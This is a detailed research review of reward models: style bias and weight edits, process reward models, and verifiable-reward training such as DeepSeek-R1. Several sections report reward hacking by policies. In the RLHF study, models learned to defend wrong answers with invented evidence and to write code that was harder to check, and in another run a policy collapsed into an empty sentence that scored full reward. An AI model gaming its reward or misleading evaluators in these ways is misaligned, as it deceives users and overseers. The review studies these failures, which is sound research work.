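BiasReducer first trains an encoder to represent these attributes, using differences between existing responses and, for most attributes, rewrites that deliberately increase or decrease one of them. It then finds the direction *C* in *h* that varies with each attribute and changes the reward model's weights:

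new *w* = *w* − λ(*w · C* ÷ *C · C*)*C*

When λ is 1, movement along *C* no longer affects the score, as in the edit by Fein and colleagues. BiasReducer sets λ separately for each attribute, using the value that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking requires the responses but not the preference labels. The stronger version then combines several edits.

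Liu, Miao and colleagues applied the stronger version to five reward models. On the hard cells of RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On JudgeBiasBench, which covers superficial qualities such as length, assertiveness and sycophancy, it rose from 67.0% to 73.9%. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 real comparisons in which people preferred a response over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Training the reward models further with a method based on *RRM* produced smaller average gains on all three tests.

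A reward model that always preferred the shorter, plainer response would score 100% on both Arena-StyleConflict and the hard cells of RM-Bench. Gains on these two tests could therefore come partly from a new bias against length, like the one Fein and colleagues found. Even after the edits, average accuracy on the hard cells was 48.0% in maths and 43.7% in programming, so on average these reward models still chose the polished wrong solution more than half the time.

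The researchers also removed about 13% of the public preference data they used to build the edits, because it shared prompts or 13-word sequences with the test sets. Developers who train on such data without removing the overlap may get inflated scores.

### Scoring a solution without its question

These tests change the style of a response. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, instead removed or changed parts of the reward model's input. They tested four maths reward models trained on correctness labels rather than preferences. Three of them score solutions step by step, an approach that has its own style problems.

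The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question, changed part of the input and measured how much the score changed. Deleting the question had little effect. Deleting all the steps and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect among the deletions, and deleting the second half of the steps often had a larger effect than deleting the first half. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones, while leaving the solution unchanged, affected the scores far more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K.

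The reward model picked solutions almost as well without seeing the question. A 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 64.4% on four tests when it wrote one solution per problem. Having the reward model pick the best of 16 solutions raised the average to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the reward model couldn't see the question.

Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on coherence rather than on whether they correctly answer the question. Their results only partly support this. A solution written for one set of numbers is wrong for another, so a good checker should change its score when the numbers in the question change. The reward models evidently compared the question with the solution when given both. Solutions also tend to repeat the question's main quantities, so deleting the question may remove little information.

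Omitted premises are the more serious concern. Response 1 to the pens problem does not use the fact that £2 buys three pens, and a scorer cannot detect this omission without seeing the question. A scorer whose scores hardly change when the question is removed probably gives little weight to such omissions.

### Convincing people without being right

A reward model's accuracy on pairs doesn't directly show what a policy will learn from its scores. RM-Bench looked for a connection using four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and policies trained with them. Policies tended to be less style-biased when their reward model was more accurate on the hard chat comparisons. RM-Bench scores also correlated with policies' results on maths, programming and safety tests (*r* = 0.55), but with so few models this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

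Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

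For the other task, programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

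| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, human judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there must come from how it presented its wrong outputs. With the first reward, evaluators did worse after training than if they had guessed.

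The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue or that contained subtle causal fallacies. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. This is reward hacking, because a well-defended wrong answer can earn the same reward as a right one.

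The time limit probably enlarged the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read in full in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small by current standards, so the sizes of these changes may not apply to newer ones. Still, many users of language models, like the evaluators, have little time to check an answer.

A 2026 experiment by Liu, Miao and colleagues suggests that training can still affect style more than quality, although a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the responses, not people. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with an unedited reward model, its quality rating hardly changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. But its average response grew from 274 to 331 words, and its verbosity rating rose from 0.53 to 0.74. When they instead trained it with the reward model edited by BiasReducer,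 its quality rating reached 4.53 and its responses averaged 285 words.

With a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B, both versions of the reward model raised quality by about the same amount, but the edited version led to shorter responses. The edited version also reduced sycophancy in both policies. This doesn't contradict the result of Fein and colleagues, because a lower sycophancy rating doesn't show whether a policy still agrees with users when they are right.

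### When style is part of quality

One objection to this work is that style can be part of what makes an answer good. Headings help readers find a claim, and a longer answer may explain more. The less readable programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment show that presentation affects how easily people can check the content. RM-Bench also doesn't fully separate style from content, because its concise responses are summaries. In chat, the correct ones average 40 tokens, compared with 423 for the Markdown versions, so the correct response in a hard comparison often contains less information than the incorrect one.

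But a reward model can favour polished style and still do well on RM-Bench. Every comparison has one correct response and one wrong one, so a model could score the better-presented answer higher whenever both were right and still reach 100%. It only needs to penalise an error by more than it rewards polish. In the Schrödinger example, the extra clause could still have added 0.19 if the error had subtracted 0.30 instead of 0.01. The wrong response would then have scored 4.37, below the correct one's 4.48.

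Fein and colleagues use a similar standard. Long and short answers may score differently, but length should not lead a reward model to choose a wrong answer over a right one. Under this standard, the newer models' bias against long correct solutions is also a fault. The Skywork V2 results suggest that a model can meet the standard without giving up the benefits of style, since the Llama version scored 97.0% on the easy cells and 86.5% on the hard ones.

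The standard is harder to apply when correctness comes in degrees. A thorough explanation with one wrong date may be more useful than a correct five-word answer, and RM-Bench's right and wrong labels don't show how much to penalise each error. The standard is even harder to apply to questions such as whether a city should close its main street to cars. Researchers could insert a false traffic figure into one response and build the same grid, but this would test whether a reward model detects the false figure, not whether it can recognise when a response weighs the considerations fairly.

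## Process reward models: scoring each step

When a response gets a single overall score, it can score well despite a false step. A reward based on the final answer, for instance, gives full marks to Response 3 in the pens problem, even though it includes a meaningless subtraction. A process reward model scores each step separately, and a good one would give that subtraction a low score. How well step scorers do this depends on how developers label the training steps and combine the step scores into one reward. Training a policy on the scores can also expose weaknesses in the scorer that ordinary tests miss.

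### Right answers with wrong working

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school maths problems in GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error was the share of problems the model got wrong. Trace error was the share of correctly answered problems for which human annotators found at least one wrong step in the model's solution.

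In the answer-based method, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and then trained on those that ended in the right answer. In the step-based method, it trained on people's worked solutions. For each test problem, the researchers sampled 96 solutions and chose one, either by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model. The reward model was either an outcome scorer, trained to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, or a step scorer, trained to predict whether all the steps so far are correct.

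| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Right answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Worked solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | Step scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome scorer | 12.7 | 3.4 |
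| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Step scorer | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With majority voting, the two methods produced similar final-answer errors, but the working of the model trained only on right answers was wrong much more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and that model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It gave the correct answer, 12, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

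The trace error rates are rough estimates, because annotators judged only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 11.4% figure would be 4.8% if both annotators had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough. The small differences in the lower rows therefore don't show which scorer is better.

Outcome scorers learned only from final answers, yet their predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer. Switching the reinforcement learning reward from right answers to outcome scores cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% for a model that never saw the human solutions.

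They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where a wrong step can be more useful for getting a high score. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings. They see step feedback as a partial safeguard, because when people rate each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no extra reward for influencing later ratings. But raters must then understand each action. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chip's power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

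In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues applied step feedback to harder problems. Step feedback clearly beat outcome feedback on MATH, a set of competition problems, and their system solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits this work as the first to show that checking steps independently improves mathematical reasoning. Lightman and colleagues also released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels for individual steps, which later developers have used to train and test their own scorers.

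### Where step labels come from

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. Steps before the marked step received the label "correct", and the marked step and all later ones received "incorrect". After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the researchers had 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

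Human labels are expensive, especially when the annotators need to be experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, which needs only the final answer. A model writes several continuations from the step in question, and the label is the share that succeed:

label = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ continuations sampled

Suppose a model writes eight continuations after "12 pens is four sets", and seven of them reach £2. The step's label is 7/8. Some versions use a tree search to decide which partial solutions to continue.

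This measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether it is valid. Most continuations of Response 3's subtraction would probably give £2, so its label would be close to 1. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, make the same objection to labelling methods that rely on final answers. Conversely, a valid first step gets a label near 0 if the problem is too hard for the model that writes the continuations.

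A correct step can also be useless, so *VersaPRM* (2025) divides steps into three classes. A GOOD step is correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and a reasonable move towards a solution. An OK step is also correct but adds little, such as a restatement of the question or a phrase like "Good job!". All other steps are BAD. A scorer trained only on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" is not trained to score a GOOD step above an OK one.

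### Turning step scores into one reward

The basic form of GRPO needs one reward for each response, so developers have to combine the step scores. Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The solution earns 0.8 under a last-step rule and 0.2 under a minimum rule.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) turned step scores into a reward in two ways because the scorers they tested have different purposes. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of eventual success at each step. They used its last estimate as the reward because that estimate takes the whole solution into account. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to identify the first wrong step, so they used its lowest score. The Skywork scorer comes in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and is separate from the Skywork models that score whole responses.

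Each rule allows a different kind of reward hacking. With the last-step rule, an early mistake doesn't lower the reward if the later text leads the scorer to rate the solution as succeeding. A policy can therefore raise its reward by making the end of a solution look successful.

With the minimum rule, the early mistake still counts, but adding a step can never raise the reward. If a policy gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step solution is free of errors with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with 95% for a single step. The safest response is therefore very short and makes no claim that could be wrong.

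Uesato and colleagues avoided this choice in their training. Their policy wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score and continued until it reached an answer or had written 15 steps. It could still keep an empty first step if that step scored highest, but it could not end the solution there.

### Changing the wording and changing the logic

Tiwari and colleagues first tested how the scorers respond to edited solutions. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of change to solutions from ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the errors. Four kinds kept the meaning, such as rewording a step, and four broke the logic or the link between the question and the solution. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers reviewed those that moved a score by more than 0.5.

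The table gives the average change in reward for the two 7-billion-parameter scorers. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
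| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either scorer, so both seem to have avoided the length and style biases common in whole-response reward models. They were less consistent in responding to broken logic. Both lowered their scores sharply when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. But the Skywork scorer barely penalised false assumptions, and the Qwen scorer lowered its scores much less when the question was completely unrelated than when its numbers were changed.

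These averages don't fully agree with the paper's description of its plots. In the description, the Skywork scorer reliably penalises unrelated questions, with most changes around −0.8, while the Qwen scorer largely misses them. In the table, however, the Qwen scorer has the larger average penalty. The table also gives the Skywork scorer a mean change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more. The description and the table can't both be right, so the test doesn't establish which scorer is better at detecting a mismatched question.

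A smaller disagreement concerns false assumptions. According to a caption, the Qwen scorer misses them, but the main text describes many drops of a full point alongside many cases with almost no change. The table's average fits the main text better. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, an average change of −0.78 would mean that the scorer caught 78% of the false assumptions.

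The Skywork scorer responds weakly to false assumptions, perhaps partly because it is meant to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer rather than check whether each step is justified. In the paper's example, the edit adds an unjustified assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues the calculation. A check of each step should reject that assumption. But if the rest of the working is unchanged, the solution may still reach the right answer, so its estimated chance of success would not need to fall much.

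### Training a policy on step scores alone

For the training test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The step scores were the only reward. One run used the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, and the other used the Qwen scorer.

With the Skywork scorer, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%.

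With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy gave the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematical error, so the lowest step score was close to perfect. Using the lowest step score as the reward makes such a response optimal unless the scorer also penalises a lack of progress.

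The researchers then asked how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording then lowered it to 0.472, a drop of 0.169. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that drop, 43% of the gain, to style.

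Most of the remaining 0.226, called the content component, is probably also reward hacking rather than better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems hardly rose. Rewording doesn't change the number of steps, the choice of method or the false claims, and a policy can learn any of these because they raise its score.

The 43% figure could also be too high, because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording had lowered their scores too, part of the 0.169 drop would come from the rewording rather than from anything the policy had learned.

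The drop is much larger than the 0.02 drop that rewording caused in the earlier test of the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer. The smaller scorer may be more sensitive to wording. Or, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, the policy may have settled on phrasing that few of the original solutions contained. In a separate test, the researchers searched directly for strings of words and symbols that raise the scores of flawed solutions, and the smaller scorer was again the easiest to exploit.

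### Are step scorers fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". In their training results with the Skywork scorer, the score rose much more than accuracy did, which supports part of this conclusion.

The paper's own table is hard to reconcile with its wider claim. Changing the numbers in the question doesn't affect the solution's fluency, yet it lowered the Qwen scorer's reward by 0.85 on average. Adding a false assumption lowered the reward by 0.78, while padding the text barely changed it. A scorer that responded only to fluency would have shown nearly the opposite pattern.

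A simpler explanation for the collapse with the Qwen scorer is that the scorer checked for errors and the empty sentence had none. The sentence's fluency did not set it apart, because almost everything a language model writes is fluent. Even a perfect error detector would give it the top score under the minimum rule. The problem is therefore mainly what the reward measured, and a three-way scheme like VersaPRM's could address it by giving less credit to correct but empty steps.

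The training runs provide limited evidence about accuracy because AIME problems are far too hard for this 1.5-billion-parameter model. If almost every response in a group is wrong, rewarding correct answers gives GRPO almost no differences in reward to learn from, so that reward might also have failed to raise accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues do not report a run that used it.

The problems may also have been too hard for the scorers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises earlier tests in which process reward models typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better in those tests.

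But however hard the problems were, a reliable scorer would have kept giving low scores to a policy that could not solve them. The Qwen scorer is the clearest example, because it caught most of the inserted errors in the first test and then gave an empty response full marks. Good results on edited solutions therefore don't show that a scorer is safe to train on.

### Training the scorer against an adversary

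One response to these weaknesses is to train the scorer on errors designed to fool it. Juneja and colleagues' version, APRM, uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One copy, the generator, takes a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it to contain an error. The other, the scorer, judges whether the step is correct. A program checks the rewritten step's algebra, numbers and units against the original to determine whether it is wrong.

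| Rewritten step | Scorer's judgment | Generator's reward | Scorer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The two models take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the scorer's examples are original correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the scorer learns to recognise new mistakes and still recognises old ones.

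The generator's errors became more subtle as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it gave the two cases equal weight and answered 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

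Juneja and colleagues tested their scorer, APRM, by using it to guide four larger models through five sets of maths problems. The best earlier scorer they tested was ReST-MCTS, which learned from labels produced by tree search. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, but the individual results in their table average about 2.3 points. On MATH500, the set most like the training data, APRM did no better than ReST-MCTS with any of the four models.

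The results were stronger when they used the scorer in training. They used GRPO to fine-tune Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on MATH problems and compared three reward signals. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

| Reward signal | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
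| None (before training) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Correct final answer | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| ReST-MCTS scorer | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| APRM scorer | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

This is a counterexample to the claim that training with step scores must end in collapse. Adversarial training can't fully explain the success, because the ReST-MCTS scorer also beat the final-answer reward. The policy was eight times larger than the one Tiwari and colleagues used, and it could already solve about three quarters of the MATH500 problems. When more of the sampled solutions are correct, training can raise step scores by favouring good reasoning instead of the most convincing wrong solution.

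The table covers only final answers, and nobody measured trace error here, so we can't tell whether the policy's reasoning became more valid. Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer accuracy and valid reasoning don't always improve together.

The scorer still missed some invalid steps. It often accepted the use of a theorem without checking that the theorem's conditions held. In one solution, a model applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms do not alternate. In another, a model applied Jensen's inequality to a function that is concave on only part of the relevant range. The second solution reached a true conclusion, so checking its final answer would not have caught the error either.

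### Combining step scores with a check on the answer

Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check on the outcome. *VeriGate* (2026) does this by using a verifier to gate step-level supervision in GRPO. It warns that policies can exploit flaws in step scorers, and calls naive reliance on these scorers as the main reward "problematic".

How developers combine the two matters, as a simple calculation shows. One option is to add them:

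reward = answer + *w* × step score

Here the answer term is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *w* is a small weight such as 0.1. A weight of 0.1 looks safe because a correct answer then adds ten times as much to the reward as a perfect step score.

However, GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and one is an empty opening with a step score of 1 while the other seven are real attempts that score 0.2 each. With *w* at 0.1, the empty response earns 0.10 and the others earn 0.02. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.026, so the empty response has an advantage of about 2.65. With *w* at 1, the rewards and their standard deviation are both ten times larger, so the advantage is the same. On problems that the policy never solves, a small weight therefore doesn't stop training from favoring empty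 responses.

Multiplying the two terms avoids this:

reward = answer × step score

Now a response gets a reward of 0 unless its answer is right, so the empty opening and Response 1 in the pens problem both get 0. If a step scorer gave Response 2 0.9 and Response 3 0.2, those would be their rewards, and training would favour the valid working in Response 2. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. This loses one of the main advantages of step scores, that they can reward progress on problems the policy can't yet solve.

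Multiplication also means that the scorer alone determines how correct answers are ranked. If it gives higher scores to elaborate working than to plain working, training will still favour elaborate working.

A different remedy is to replace the learned scorer with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back a learned judge, which is opaque and open to gaming, after checking final answers by program had removed that problem. In its method, each building block of a solution declares its input and output types, and a program checks every step against those declarations. If the types included units, the check would reject Response 3 for subtracting pounds from pens. It would still accept a step that put the pens into sets of four instead of three, because the units would be right.

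### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers are now building step scorers for work other than maths. PRO-Step trains one for systems that retrieve documents while they reason, where each step must be both logically valid and supported by the retrieved passages. The scorer writes out its reasons before it judges a step. Its scores guide a search for better and worse responses, which are then paired to train the policy. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols, predicting both whether there is an error and what type it is.

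Tiwari and colleagues describe step scores as rapidly becoming the backbone of reasoning systems, while VeriGate advises against making them the main training reward. These positions are partly compatible, because a scorer can help choose between finished solutions or select training data even if a policy could exploit it as a direct reward. A flawed scorer has far fewer chances to go wrong when it is used to pick the best of 96 solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did, than when thousands of updates all push towards higher scores.

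The two training tests from 2025 and 2026 used policies with 12 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and had opposite results. They don't show how well step rewards would work in the much larger training runs behind leading models, or how widely the developers of those models use step rewards.

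## Rewarding reasoning only through the answer it leads to

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of step scorers by grading only the final answer. The model writes a chain of thought and then an answer, and a program checks the answer to determine the reward. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to train most current reasoning models. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it the standard way to obtain strong chains of thought.

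In the pens problem, Responses 2 and 3 would get the same reward, so this kind of reward can improve reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning leads to right answers more often.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an influential account of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its first model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. For each question the policy wrote 16 responses, and GRPO compared their rewards:

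reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for programs, whether the code passed a set of tests. The model earned the format reward just by putting its reasoning between two markers before the answer. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

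R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer throughout training, and it checked its work and tried alternative methods more often, although the reward did not require any of this. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length late in training.

However, the chains were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. Training did not favour reasoning that a person could follow, because a mixed-language chain received the same reward as a clear one if both led to the right answer.

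DeepSeek built a second model, R1, to fix this. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the chain that were in the target language. After that, it ran another round of supervised fine-tuning, which included non-reasoning tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added reward models for general requests only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

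| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | CNMO 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| R1 after the second set of examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

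The final R1 did far better than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model. But R1-Zero stayed ahead on CNMO, a Chinese maths olympiad, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The stages changed several things at once, so R1's lower scores on these two tests can't be put down to readability alone. DeepSeek tested the language reward separately and found that it slightly lowered performance.

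R1's training therefore graded the chain of thought to some extent. Besides the language reward, a safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The language reward measures a surface feature, since a chain written entirely in English can still skip steps.

### Why valid reasoning should win on average

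Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that checking only answers favours valid chains anyway. Suppose a share *p* of the policy's chains are valid. Valid chains reach the right answer at rate *a*, and flawed chains at rate *b*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so with a large group of responses:

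mean reward = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Valid chains earn *a* on average. Subtracting the mean leaves (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), and GRPO divides this by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Doing the same for flawed chains gives:

average advantage of valid chains = (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) ÷ σ

average advantage of flawed chains = −*p*(*a* − *b*) ÷ σ

If *a* is greater than *b*, training makes valid chains more probable and flawed ones less probable, even when valid chains are rare to begin with. For example, let *p* be 0.3, *a* be 0.9 and *b* be 0.2. The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Out of 100 responses:

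| Chains | Right answer (advantage +1.2) | Wrong answer (advantage −0.83) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 valid | 27 | 3 | +1.0 |
| 70 flawed | 14 | 56 | −0.43 |

The 14 flawed chains with right answers get the same +1.2 as the 27 valid ones, so training reinforces them just as strongly. Valid reasoning gains only because it reaches the right answer more often. If flawed chains reached the right answer 80% of the time instead of 20%, the average advantages would shrink to about +0.19 for valid chains and −0.08 for flawed ones. Both would be zero at *b* = *a* and would change sign if *b* exceeded *a*. Wen, Liu and colleagues accept that *a* may not always exceed *b*. A bias from pretraining might produce right answers, and RLVR would then reinforce it.

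The condition also compares averages, so it can hold even when a shortcut gains more than valid reasoning. Suppose 10 of the 70 flawed chains use a trick that always works on the training problems, and the other 60 produce only four right answers between them. The flawed chains still have 14 right answers, so every figure in the table stays the same. But the trick, an example of Xu's "clever slacker", has an average advantage of +1.2, compared with +1.0 for valid reasoning.

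The derivation applies to any feature that is more common in chains with right answers, not only validity. Wen, Liu and colleagues themselves substitute "long" and "short" for "correct" and "incorrect" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. A habit such as writing "wait" could spread the same way, even if it didn't contribute to the answer. The derivation also doesn't show that a model uses the chain it writes. Other researchers have tested this on 40 tasks.

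### When base models get many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. A single attempt per problem can miss problems that a model solves only occasionally, so they measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

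The RLVR models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in maths, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions that includes many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

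Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. For two AIME problems, they calculated the probability of the trained model's responses under the base model and found that the responses resembled ones the base model was already likely to write. Distillation from a stronger reasoning model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's.

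DeepSeek's own account is partly consistent with this. The company notes that its base model had been trained on a large amount of maths and code, so it could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

A right answer in a maths test may be a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely as *k* grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The base model also overtook the trained model in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

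### Counting only valid solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues object that pass@k still gives base models too much credit. On AIME, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

A base model's guesses are much better than random. One problem from the AIME 2024 math competition is about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in this experiment, wrongly concluded that the rhombus must be a square, then placed the crossing point away from the origin, contradicting the problem. As in Response 3, the faulty reasoning still led to the correct answer, 480.

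Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the chain and the answer are correct. Suppose a model writes ten responses to a problem, four have the right answer and only one of those has a valid chain. For three attempts drawn at random from the ten:

pass@3 = 1 − (ways to choose 3 of the 6 wrong answers ÷ ways to choose 3 of 10) = 1 − 20/120 = 0.83

CoT-Pass@3 = 1 − (ways to choose 3 of the 9 other responses ÷ ways to choose 3 of 10) = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30

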